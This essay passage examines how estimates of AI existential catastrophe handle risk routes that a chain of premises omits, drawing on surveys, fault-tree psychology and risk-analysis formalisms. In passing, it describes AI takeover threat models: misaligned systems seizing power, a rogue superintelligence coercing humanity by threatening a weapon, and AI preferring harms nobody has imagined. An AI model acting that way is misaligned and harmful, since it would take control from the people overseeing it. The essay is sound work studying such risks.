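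In one example he sketches, job losses turn the public against AI, a slowdown in building data centres makes computing power scarce, and terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government then restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

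Someone could give every source its own chain and still miss this future. The misuse chain leaves it out because the terrorist attack is too small to count as a catastrophe, and the misalignment chain leaves it out because no AI takes over. Both probabilities could be correct, since each chain covers only catastrophes that one cause is enough to produce by itself.

Barak's estimate differs from Bostrom's largely because Bostrom's catch-all is for hazards nobody has imagined, while Barak's is mostly for combinations of familiar ones. Barak's event is also much broader, since an outcome can be very bad for the United States without being permanent. An accumulation of partial failures seems more likely to cause a terrible decade than an irreversible loss for humanity, so his guess about the hot mess shouldn't be applied to existential catastrophe.

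Chin covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental harm; and geopolitical conflict. Chin chose them because they are commonly discussed, so the list gives little information about rarely discussed ones. Chin says in a list of limitations that the six aren't exhaustive, and also notes that each pathway shows only one scenario.

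Chin's method can still help in finding unlisted routes. It describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional, whether it involves one agent or several, and whether it follows a straight causal line or spreads through feedback. The options give 192 combinations. The six risks cover 31, even if every dimension that Chin marks as "variable" counts as covering all its options. For example, none of the six combines intentional harm with several interacting agents. That gap might prompt an author to consider rival governments that each deliberately use AI propaganda and together wreck the institutions they all depend on. Many of the empty combinations will be harmless or make little sense, so their number does not indicate the size of the residual.

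Sienicki and Sienicki's equation makes the gap easier to see, but they call its first term an accounting identity and leave every value blank. An author who uses the equation therefore has to find a number for the residual elsewhere.

### Narrowing the event

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum addressed a narrower question in a 2017 paper. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its causes. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and their probabilities multiply as in a chain, while an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough.

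Leaving out a cause at an OR gate makes the estimate too low. Two independent causes at 10% each give 19%, and a third at 10% would raise that to 27%. Leaving out a condition at an AND gate makes the estimate too high. A fault tree gives an author an obvious place to add a missing route, but it doesn't guarantee that the tree is complete. Barrett and Baum's tree covers catastrophe from superintelligence and concentrates on systems that become superintelligent by repeatedly improving themselves. Chin describes it as a model of the "major pathways". It leaves out catastrophes involving weaker AI.

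Bentham's Bulldog also narrowed the event, to catastrophe from misaligned AI. His five stages are things that could prevent it, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed:

1. Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power: 10%.
2. Ordinary training with human feedback makes the AI safe: 70%.
3. Researchers find better methods that make it safe: 70%.
4. People catch AI systems misbehaving, shut them down and ban them: 60%.
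5. AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity: 20%.

The probability that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three parts of the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had replied in advance that he was conditioning on the failure of the earlier stages, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but objects to taking an "outside view" of each stage, meaning a modest guess that doesn't depend on the details. He imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels reasonable for a year they know nothing about. Multiplied together, those guesses imply a 63% chance of doom. Casual guesses can therefore raise or lower the estimated chance of doom, depending on whether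 the stages lead to survival or catastrophe.

Harms then names four things the stages miss, and they need different treatment.

Bentham's Bulldog had already given misuse a probability of about 8%, outside the chain. Harms replies that the book's thesis would be just as true if people used a superintelligence to build a bioweapon. The two disagree about which event to estimate.

Harms writes that even if nearly all superintelligent systems are aligned, one that isn't might seize control by threatening to release a weapon that could kill all life. Bentham's Bulldog assumes that alignment succeeds at stage 2 or 3 in about 82% of futures. If an unaligned system took over in 3% of those, his estimate would almost double.

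It's less clear that this belongs in a residual. In Harms's paraphrase of stage 2, which Bentham's Bulldog accepted, alignment means that these systems pose no existential threat. Stage 2 would then have failed in any future where a rogue wins, so the 70% should be lower. But lowering stages 2 and 3 to 68% only raises the product to 2.9%, because the later stages still prevent catastrophe in most of the futures newly counted as failures. If Harms is right about what one rogue could do, accounting for this route within the chain would also require Bentham's Bulldog to give those later stages less chance of working.

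People might gradually lose power to AI, or give up their humanity to keep up with it. Either outcome is an unlisted variant if the AI systems' goals are slightly wrong. If the systems do exactly what their owners want and competition causes the harm, it is an unlisted source, which the 2.6% was not meant to cover.

Harms points out that a story in which humans stay in power also depends on many assumptions, and that nobody should expect to have found every way it could fail. He doesn't estimate the probability of unlisted routes. His argument shows that it is above zero, but is consistent with a value as small as a tenth of a percentage point.

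### How a narrow figure becomes a total

Bentham's Bulldog introduces 2.6% as his credence in extinction from misalignment, but in the passage that Harms quotes, he soon restates it as the odds that AI will kill everyone or take control of the world from humans, without limiting it to misalignment. Harms ends his paraphrase of the five stages by saying that the "remaining 2.6% of worlds have an existential catastrophe", which implies that the other 97.4% have none.

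Harms mentions the 8% for misuse a few paragraphs later, so he knew the 2.6% was incomplete, but a reader who copied only the summary would not know this. If the 2.6% and the 8% don't overlap, they add up to 10.6%, about four times the figure in the summary. That sum is rough, because the 8% covers the near future and the 2.6% has no time limit. The sum also includes nothing for unknown routes.

Quoting a broad estimate can also blur what it covers, as happened with Christiano's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines "P(doom)" as the probability that AI will cause an existentially catastrophic outcome, and lists Christiano at 46%. But his 46% is for humanity losing its future within ten years of building powerful AI, whatever the cause. Futurism's *AI Caramba*, an article about AI ending humanity, reports a different figure from a podcast, a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover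 with many or most humans dead.

These figures are consistent. Christiano's breakdown gives an 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover, which fits what he said on the podcast. But the choice of event changes how he compares with other people. Grey and Segerie list him at 46%, close to Holden Karnofsky at 50%, whereas his 22% for takeover would have put him close to Yoshua Bengio at 20%.

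Grey and Segerie list estimates from 0% to 99.9% without naming any routes, though they warn that definitions of doom vary and that many experts give no time frame. A direct guess at the total presumably includes some probability for unlisted routes, unlike a chain with no allowance for them, but readers cannot see how much. A reader who added a further allowance would count those routes twice.

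## Choosing how to represent the missing routes

An author who believes that her chain leaves routes out has to decide how to account for them in her estimate. She can add a term for them, widen her steps or categories to include them, or multiply the chain's product by some factor. She can also combine the chain's estimate with one for the case where her argument is wrong, or leave the product unchanged and call it a lower bound.

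The table applies each form to Carlsmith's chain of probabilities, which gives a 5.1% chance of the same event as before, a catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking by 2070. The two percentage points added for missing routes are the most he allows for them. The other inputs are invented.

| Form | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added term | 5.1% plus 2 points for all other routes | 7.1% |
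| Broader step | Difficulty premise reworded, later premises re-estimated | 6.1% |
| Multiplier | 5.1% × 1.39 | 7.1% |
| Mixture | 70% weight on the chain, 30% on the argument being wrong | 4.2% or 8.1% |
| Lower bound | None | At least 5.1% |

The multiplier gives the same total as the added term because 1.39 is the factor that adds two points. An author can usually tune any of the first four forms to give the total she wants. The forms give different totals when she revises an input, so the choice should depend on how she thinks the missing risk would change with the named risk.

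### An added term

Nuclear engineers had the same argument over the 1975 US Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the risk from nuclear power plants by listing accident scenarios and their probabilities. Critics replied that no finite list could cover the infinitely many possible scenarios, so careful work on the listed ones gave no assurance about the rest.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) accepted the point in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* and changed the formalism. They define a risk analysis as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its probability and its consequences. They add a category N+1, called "other", to the N scenarios on the list. This category is defined to contain every scenario not listed elsewhere, which makes the list logically complete.

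They admit that this looks like a trick, but argue that it replaces an emotional question about things nobody has thought of with an ordinary one about the probability of the "other" category. Analysts can then look for evidence. They always know, for example, that nothing in the category has happened yet, because otherwise it would be on the list. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, determines how much this should count.

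Kaplan and Garrick rejected the critics' further conclusion that nobody should build reactors. They argued that any alternative to reactors also needs a risk analysis, which will be incomplete too, so incompleteness can't by itself favour one option. That seems right, but one analysis can still omit more than another. A new technology probably has more undiscovered ways to fail than one with a century of accidents behind it.

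Their category is awkward in one respect, because a triplet must include consequences as well as a probability, and unlisted accidents could range from a burst pipe to a ruined region. An estimate of existential catastrophe avoids this problem because the definition of the event already fixes how bad the outcome is.

An author who adds a term for the missing routes assumes that she hasn't already counted the same futures in one of her steps. Adding a term is the best choice when readers need a total and she can say which premises are false in the futures it covers. A bare number works badly because readers can't tell what it covers and it stays the same when the premises change.

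### Broader steps and exhaustive categories

An author can also widen a step until it includes the missing routes. Carlsmith's difficulty premise requires that aligned systems be *much* harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive. If she reworded this as "at least somewhat harder", raised her credence from 40% to 55%, and left the other credences unchanged, the product would rise to 7.1%.

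That is too high, because she chose the later credences for futures in which alignment is very hard. Fewer developers will fail at alignment in the futures she added. If the later premises are half as likely to all be true there, the added futures contribute about one percentage point and the total is 6.1%.

Broadening a step assumes that the author can re-estimate every later step. Broadening works for variants that differ from the chain in one detail. It fails when the wording becomes so general that nobody knows what evidence bears on it, or when the author broadens the wording but still thinks only of the original cases.

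Some authors go further and look for categories that cover every possibility. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, AI researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a set in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of harms that AI could do to a whole society. They sort the harms by who is accountable:

- No single group is mainly responsible for the AI that did the harm.
- One group built it and didn't expect it to have a large effect.
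- The builders expected a large effect, but a good one.
- The builders knew it would do harm as a side effect and went ahead.
- Criminals built or used it to do harm.
- A state used it as a weapon.

Any harm from AI should fit somewhere on this list, including harms nobody has imagined, but the list doesn't give the probability of each type. Suppose a reader assigns Carlsmith's 5.1% to the third type, assuming that his argument covers all of it. Her total risk from AI is 6.1% if she gives each of the other five types 0.2%, and 20.1% if she gives each of them 3%.

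Many exhaustive lists are also possible. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, point out that different methods of identifying scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem. For example, a takeover by AI that many companies built together belongs to Critch and Russell's first type, but would be grouped with other cases of misalignment in a list organised by the AI's goals. It therefore makes sense to search for routes using more than one such list. An author who does this still risks treating a category as empty because she can't think of an example.

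### A multiplier

A multiplier makes the missing risk proportional to the named risk, which is plausible if the same causes drive both. For example, if AI progress is faster than expected, most routes to catastrophe become more likely, whether or not the chain includes them. A multiplier is most useful where past cases show what share of the total risk usually comes from the named routes, as accident records do in some branches of engineering.

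Multiplying the probability by a fixed factor fails when the risk from the named routes is large. The factor of 1.39 that suits Carlsmith's estimate would turn the 77% from Soares's three-premise chain into 107%. Multiplying the odds by 1.39 instead keeps the result below 100%, and gives 82% for Soares and 7.0% for Carlsmith.

A more serious problem remains even with odds, because closing one route can leave the others open. If a breakthrough made alignment easier and cut the difficulty premise from 40% to 4%, Carlsmith's product would fall to about 0.5%, and the multiplier would leave only 0.2 points for everything else. But the breakthrough would also move futures out of his chain and into the case where alignment isn't much harder and someone may still be careless. At the lower of the two sets of rates used earlier for futures outside the chain, the residual would rise from 1.2 points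 to about 1.4. An author who used the multiplier to decide whether to fund the breakthrough would overestimate how much safer it made the world.

### A mixture that allows for error

The forms so far take the chain's reasoning as given. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

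P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A risk report can supply only the chance of catastrophe if its argument holds. Suppose a report puts that at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility of a flaw.

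Allowing for the possibility that an argument is wrong can raise or lower an estimate. Carlsmith's chain gives a 5.1% chance of catastrophe. If the argument has a 70% chance of being sound, it contributes 0.7 × 5.1%, or about 3.6 percentage points. The 30% chance that it is unsound adds 4.5 points if the chance of catastrophe in that case is 15%, which raises the total to 8.1%. If the chance in that case is only 2%, it adds 0.6 points, and the total falls to 4.2%.

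The estimate rises if the probability of catastrophe in the other branch is above 5.1% and falls if it is below. Ord and colleagues concede that their correction can work in either direction. It raises the estimates in the cases they study because those estimates are so tiny that practically any alternative is higher, and it lowers extremely high estimates. With the same weights and 15% in the other branch, Soares's 77% falls to 58%.

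They also say that the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, perhaps moving 10% to 10.001%. That is true of arguments with a very small chance of being flawed, like those in physics, but the correction does matter for a chain of personal judgements about the next fifty years, where a 30% chance of a serious flaw seems a modest estimate. If each of six premises had an independent 6% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all six were sound would be only 69%.

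#### What counts as a flaw

The statement that the argument is sound (A) differs from the statement that all its steps are true (C). Carlsmith gives C a probability of about 5%, but he could still be almost certain that his reasoning was good. If it was good and a premise turns out false, the argument hasn't failed, because it already allowed for a false premise.

Ord and colleagues divide soundness into an adequate theory, an adequate model derived from it, and correct calculations. Two of their historical examples involve missing routes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Better modelling could have caught this, since the designers knew the relevant physics. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat loss that it was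 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate left out radioactive heating, which better modelling couldn't have caught because nobody knew about radioactivity.

The mixture can therefore count missing routes twice. If "sound" includes covering every route that matters, the 15% in the other branch already allows for missing routes, and adding two percentage points would count some of them again. If "sound" only means that the credences are reasonable, the term for missing routes belongs inside the first branch. The total is then 0.7 × 7.1% + 0.3 × 15%, or 9.5%, whereas adding the two points at the end would give 10.1%.

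A mixture is the right form when an author is mainly worried that her own framework is wrong. She can also use it to see how much a second argument helps. If two arguments each have a 30% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, there is a 9% chance that both are flawed. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, was stronger because it gave three successive reasons why black holes made there wouldn't destroy the Earth. Rewriting the same chain of reasoning with fewer steps doesn't help much, because both versions are likely to share the same mistakes.

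The weakness of the mixture is that it requires a probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, which Ord and colleagues call the most difficult component to estimate. An author who has no basis for choosing between 2% and 15% for this probability can't use the mixture to tell whether her first estimate was too high or too low.

### A lower bound and nothing else

An author can also report only that the risk is at least 5.1%. She has to trust her inputs, but she doesn't need a view about the missing routes.

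*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts that dealt mostly with AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons. Participants suggested that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds, because they can model only a few of the possible scenarios. According to the paper, such estimates are useful for finding the main pathways and comparing ways to reduce risk, but less suitable for setting risk thresholds or showing that a system is safe.

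A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but can't show that it is low enough. Suppose a government will allow a project only if the risk is below 5%. A sound lower bound of 5.1% is enough to refuse it. If the limit is 6%, the same bound isn't enough to decide, and an official who approves the project is in effect assuming that the missing routes add less than 0.9 percentage points. By giving a lower bound, the author claims no more than she knows, but anyone who needs a total has to guess the rest, often with less knowledge than she has.

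### Can anyone assign a probability to the undescribed?

Every form except the lower bound requires a judgement about routes nobody has described, and some philosophers doubt that such a judgement can mean anything.

The problem first came up over scientific theories. Using Bayes' theorem to revise the probabilities of theories requires knowing how probable the evidence is under each one. The proposed theories may all be false, so the list has to include the hypothesis that none of them is true, which the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed in 1970 as the catch-all hypothesis. This hypothesis makes no definite prediction, so it's hard to say how probable any evidence would be under it. Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that working out that probability would mean predicting the future history of science.

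Salmon's way round the problem was to compare two named theories at a time. The ratio of their probabilities after the evidence is

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(E | H1) × P(H1)] / [P(E | H2) × P(H2)],

where H1 and H2 are the theories and E is the evidence. The catch-all doesn't appear. This is fine for choosing between theories, but it's no use to someone estimating total risk. She could learn that takeover by hacking is three times as likely as takeover by bribery without learning how likely either is.

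Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Dark Speculation*. They argue that probabilities can be assigned only to distinct events that someone can describe. Drug regulators can meet this condition because doctors know what liver damage looks like. Many of the possible harms from advanced AI are ones nobody has imagined, so nobody can assign them probabilities.

The objection is weaker against an estimate of a single outcome. There are three possible events: a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070 in which all of Carlsmith's premises are true, one in which at least one premise is false, and no such catastrophe. These events don't overlap, and together they cover every possibility. The second is clearly defined even though it includes routes nobody can describe. Carpenter and colleagues need to know how bad each unimagined event would be because they are trying to estimate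 how much damage AI will do, as an insurer would. Estimating only whether a catastrophe happens doesn't require that information.

Kaplan and Garrick offer a way to assign a probability to such an event. They treat probability as a degree of confidence and measure it by comparing the event with a draw from a basket of 1,000 numbered lottery coupons. An author can ask whether a catastrophe outside her chain seems more likely than drawing one of the first five coupons and less likely than drawing one of the first hundred. If both seem true, her probability is between 0.5% and 10%. The method assumes that people can always compare two uncertain events, and a critic may deny that they can here. But an author who can't narrow the range can still report it, and even a wide range tells readers more than no estimate.

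People who have to make decisions about AI can't wait for a better estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster before its last launch without any large trials to rely on. The paper argues that the probabilities in such decisions are often imprecise and contested, but that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Decision-makers therefore need some allowance for missing routes, though this argument doesn't show that any particular allowance is well founded.

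Part of Salmon's problem remains. If researchers invented a test that caught most deceptive AI systems, an author could work out roughly how it changed the probability of the difficulty premise. She would have much less idea how it changed the probability of routes she can't describe, since some may involve deception and others may not.

Kaplan and Garrick's evidence is that nothing in the "other" category has happened so far. If unlisted catastrophes had a 2% chance of happening each year, the probability of ten years without one would be 82%. At 0.2% a year, it would be 98%. Ten years without one therefore favour the lower rate, but only by a factor of 1.2. Years before anyone built powerful AI may also provide little evidence about the years after.

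### Turning unimagined routes into named ones

Carpenter and colleagues propose to shrink the undescribed part. They sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those known only to God. One team would write detailed stories of disasters that haven't happened, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Each new story would move an event from the unimagined category to the imagined one.

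They model this on an exercise the US government already runs with insurers. In one round, the government described a car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of radioactive caesium, and asked insurers to estimate their losses. Separating the scenario writers from the underwriters also helps, because people who didn't invent a frightening story may find it easier to call it improbable.

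The paper's mathematics shows that analysts who don't speculate in this way underestimate the risk. They underestimate it by the share of imaginable disasters they miss, multiplied by the frequency and average cost of imaginable disasters. If imaginable disasters cost $10 billion a year on average and an analyst notices only 30% of them, her estimate is $7 billion too low. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that analysts overlook some disasters, so it isn't evidence about how much real analysts miss.

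The method also leaves out the unimagined risks, which Carpenter and colleagues treat as something their model doesn't explain. Its running estimate adds up only the observed and imagined risks, so it is another lower bound, although it should rise as the stories accumulate. The researchers warn that analysts who have speculated a lot may become overconfident and underestimate the remaining risk. They add that a misaligned AI might prefer harmful actions that people haven't thought of, in which case the remaining routes could become more dangerous as the list gets longer.

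### What AI risk modellers recommend

Recent work on AI risk modelling puts more effort into improving the list of routes than into estimating how much it leaves out. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that analysts should build scenarios and estimate probabilities together, because scenarios are needed for a comprehensive picture and estimates for decisions about trade-offs. They find that published scenarios usually cover one area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and often leave out part of the path from the source of the danger to the harm.

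They also recommend combining probabilities with firm guarantees that certain unacceptable events can't happen, a combination they found in all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation. Guarantees are attractive here because they could block routes nobody has thought of. For example, proof that a system can't act outside a sealed network would rule out every plan that requires such access. But according to the paper, strong guarantees are hard to obtain because current AI systems are opaque, so for now guarantees can't replace an estimate of the residual.

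Jackson and colleagues ask researchers to develop ways to check how much of the range of risks a model covers and decide whether its result is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound. They recommend choosing the type of estimate according to its use. A rough lower bound may be enough for deciding which safeguards to fund first, while a threshold for stopping a project may need a deliberately high estimate. Their recommendations don't include a rule for estimating how much risk the model leaves out.

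They do recommend using several models instead of one, and suggest combining them by Bayesian model averaging, as weather forecasters do. This extends the mixture to many arguments and weights each model by how well it has predicted events. Nobody can score models of AI catastrophe this way, because the catastrophes haven't happened, so the weights would have to come largely from judgement.

The paper says that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence, which is reasonable if the models make different mistakes. But five chains by authors who have read the same books may all leave out the same route, and averaging them won't add it. The models' weights also add up to one, which leaves nothing for the possibility that all of them are wrong. An author who wants to allow for that must reserve some weight for "none of these models" and decide how likely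 a catastrophe would be in that case, which brings back Shimony's catch-all.

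## Sizing the residual by asking people

Every way of representing the missing routes except the lower bound needs a number for them, and most of the numbers so far have been one author's guess about his own list. Asking many people might be better. At least one group has asked AI risk researchers, and psychologists have studied for decades how people answer questions about an "other" category. Their results suggest that the answer depends a lot on what else is on the list.

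### A survey with an "other" option

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers working on AI safety or governance. They got 75 replies and published a summary in 2021. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had occurred:

- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to take over the world.
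- **Influence-seeking:** developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- **War:** humans fight a war that ends in existential catastrophe, which would not have happened without developments in AI.
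- **Misuse:** people cause the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI, other than in such a war.
- **Other scenarios.**

The last option, "other", had the highest median, at 20%. The medians for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%. The mean was also highest for "other", at 25%, compared with 15 to 18% for each named scenario.

The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, because medians don't have to add up to 100% even when each person's answers do. Rescaling them to total 100% would put "other" at 24 to 29%, close to its mean. So these researchers gave unlisted scenarios roughly between a fifth and a bit over a quarter of the risk.

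The respondents disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. A quarter of respondents gave the superintelligence scenario a probability of 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. They were also unsure of their own answers. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing answers at random.

Some respondents described what they had in mind by "other". Most of their scenarios had no public write-up, and people had explored the rest in less detail than the five on the list. Much of the 20% may therefore belong to routes that somebody already knew about and an author could find by asking around. Clarke and colleagues also told respondents not to give estimates for scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour. Anyone who applied that rule to "other" must have had particular scenarios in mind, because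 they couldn't have spent an hour thinking about a route they had never imagined. The survey didn't separate those scenarios from the unimagined ones, so we can't use its result to estimate how probable the unimagined ones are.

The event was also very broad. Clarke and colleagues meant to include any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would cover a nuclear war that happened because nobody had built an AI able to prevent it. The researchers agreed, and said they should have made this clear in the instructions. They also admitted that the scenarios weren't cleanly separated and that they would do many things differently in another survey. They wanted people to treat the results only as "signposts".

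The 20% for "other" also calls for caution because the number of options could have influenced it. Someone with no opinion who divided 100% equally among six options would give each about 17%, which isn't far below 20%. The respondents weren't simply dividing equally, because most of them gave several scenarios 10% or less, but a list of ten named scenarios might still have produced a lower figure for "other".

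No later survey seems to have repeated the question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety research and their agreement with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The results help explain why experts disagree about the risk, but they don't divide it among routes. Field writes that data are still lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

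### From a share to a total

A share like 20% isn't yet a probability of catastrophe. The backwards check on Carlsmith's chain turned a share into a total by dividing his product by the share of catastrophes that fit his premises. If *u* is the share that happen by unlisted routes, the same rule is

total = named / (1 − *u*).

The table applies it to his 5.1%.

| Share by unlisted routes (*u*) | Residual | Total |
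|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 points | 5.7% |
| 20% | 1.3 points | 6.4% |
| 25% | 1.7 points | 6.8% |
| 50% | 5.1 points | 10.2% |
| 75% | 15.3 points | 20.4% |

Adding *u* times the named risk is an easy mistake, and it understates the total. The error is small when *u* is 20%, giving 6.1% instead of 6.4%, but at 50% it gives 7.7% instead of 10.2%. Errors in *u* also matter more as *u* grows. Raising it from 20% to 25% adds 0.4 percentage points to the total, while raising it from 70% to 75% adds 3.4.

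The survey's 20% is the share outside a list that already includes war and misuse. Carlsmith's chain includes neither, so the 20% doesn't cover much of what he leaves out. Applying it to his estimate would give a total of 6.4%, which fits his allowance of one or two points, but that total would still omit much of the risk from war and misuse.

The three scenarios closest to his are superintelligence, influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals, in which misaligned AI systems take control of the future. The median respondent gave them a combined 50%. If that is the share his chain covers, the total is 10.2%.

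The scenarios match Carlsmith's premises only roughly. In the easy-to-measure scenario, humanity has to lose only some of its influence, so part of that scenario falls short of his disempowerment premise. Some of the "other" scenarios might satisfy all his premises. If his chain covers 40% of the risk, the total is 12.8%, and if it covers 60%, the total is 8.5%. All of these totals cover every kind of AI catastrophe, and much of the increase comes from causes he excluded on purpose, so they don't show that one or two points is too little for power-seeking catastrophes that fail one of his premises.

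A bigger problem is that the 5.1% and the 50% come from different people. Using a share taken from other people can fail in the same way as a fixed multiplier. Dividing Soares's 77% by 50%, for example, gives 154%.

The respondents' own estimates agree with the 10.2% only if the time periods are ignored. According to the blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, their median probability of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, with no deadline. Half of that is 5%, almost exactly Carlsmith's figure, but his figure only covers the period to 2070. For the 50 years ending in 2070, the respondents' median was about 5%, and half of that is 2.5%.

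### Out of sight, out of mind

The survey respondents had to judge how much a list left out. In a well-known experiment, psychologists gave people the same task with a list of reasons a car won't start.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with six branches for causes such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. Some saw the full diagram and others saw one with three of the named branches removed. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and the main results.

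If people who saw the pruned diagram noticed the missing branches, they would add the probability of those branches to "other". The last column of the table shows how high "other" would then be, based on the answers of people who saw the full diagram.

| Participants and missing branches | "Other", full diagram | "Other", pruned diagram | "Other" if nothing were lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
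| Students; battery, fuel system and engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students moved only about 16% of the missing probability to "other", and the second group moved about 28%. They assigned the rest to the branches still shown. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved only about 41% of the missing probability to "other".

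The instructions had told everyone who saw a pruned diagram that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", but people still allowed too little for what was missing. Risk estimates often include the same kind of warning.

A reader of Carlsmith's chain who gave 14.0% of the risk to unlisted routes when the consistent answer was 46.8% would report a total of 5.9% instead of 9.6%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. Leaving out routes can therefore lower someone's estimate of the total as well as their estimate for "other".

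The experiment measured consistency, not accuracy. Nobody checked why real cars failed to start, so the people with the full diagram could have been further from the truth. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, which suggests that a full diagram can exaggerate small causes. The groups were also small, with 13 mechanics seeing the full diagram and 16 the pruned one.

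Later work has supported the basic finding. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who knew less, but they still didn't adjust completely for missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for the bias: missing causes might not come to mind (availability), people might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they might trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important causes (credibility). Knowing which of these affects AI estimates would help, because they call for different remedies. Asking people to list causes might help with availability, but someone who trusts the author's list too much needs to hear how the author made it.

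These experiments are a good reason to distrust a small allowance for "other", especially from someone who has just spent a long time studying the named routes, but they don't provide a correction factor for the 2021 survey. The mechanics' odds for "other" were about a third of what they should have been. If the AI researchers had neglected it as badly, their 20% should have been about 42%. But nobody had removed branches from the researchers' list, and many of them thought about such scenarios for a living. They could also have given "other" too much, for instance because a high number seemed suitably humble.

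### Why describing a route can raise the total

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). According to their theory, people judge the probability of a description and not of the event itself, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as against B is

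support(A) / [support(A) + support(B)].

Replacing a general description of an event with a more detailed one, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases the support people see for that event. The details may remind people of cases they had forgotten or make cases they already had in mind more prominent.

Suppose a chain has 60 units of support and "everything else" has 15. The unlisted share is then 15/75, or 20%. If describing a few of the routes in "everything else" raises its support to 30, the share becomes 30/90, or 33%. Carlsmith's total would then rise from 6.4% to 7.7%, even though nothing in the world has changed.

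In one experiment, people put the probability that a death in the United States was from cancer at 18%, from a heart attack at 22%, and from other natural causes at 33%, for a total of 73%. Another group, asked for a single estimate for all natural causes, said 58%. Psychologists call this pattern subadditivity, and they have also found it in physicians and options traders.

People may be treating the list as a hint, since an experimenter who mentions cancer presumably has a reason. Tversky and Koehler tested this by having people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People had no reason to treat their own phone number as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

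An experiment on search planning is closer to the problem of unlisted routes. Researchers gave 32 men with search-planning experience an invented case of a missing person and asked how likely it was that the person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways this could have happened gave it a higher probability than those who first considered the possibilities inside the area. "Outside the area" corresponds to "outside the chain" in an estimate of AI risk.

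An increase like this may be justified. An author who reads about gradual loss of control for the first time may realise that her total was too low because she had never considered it. But her total may already have been sensible, and she may now be giving the story extra weight because she can picture it. She can't tell from the experiments which of these has happened.

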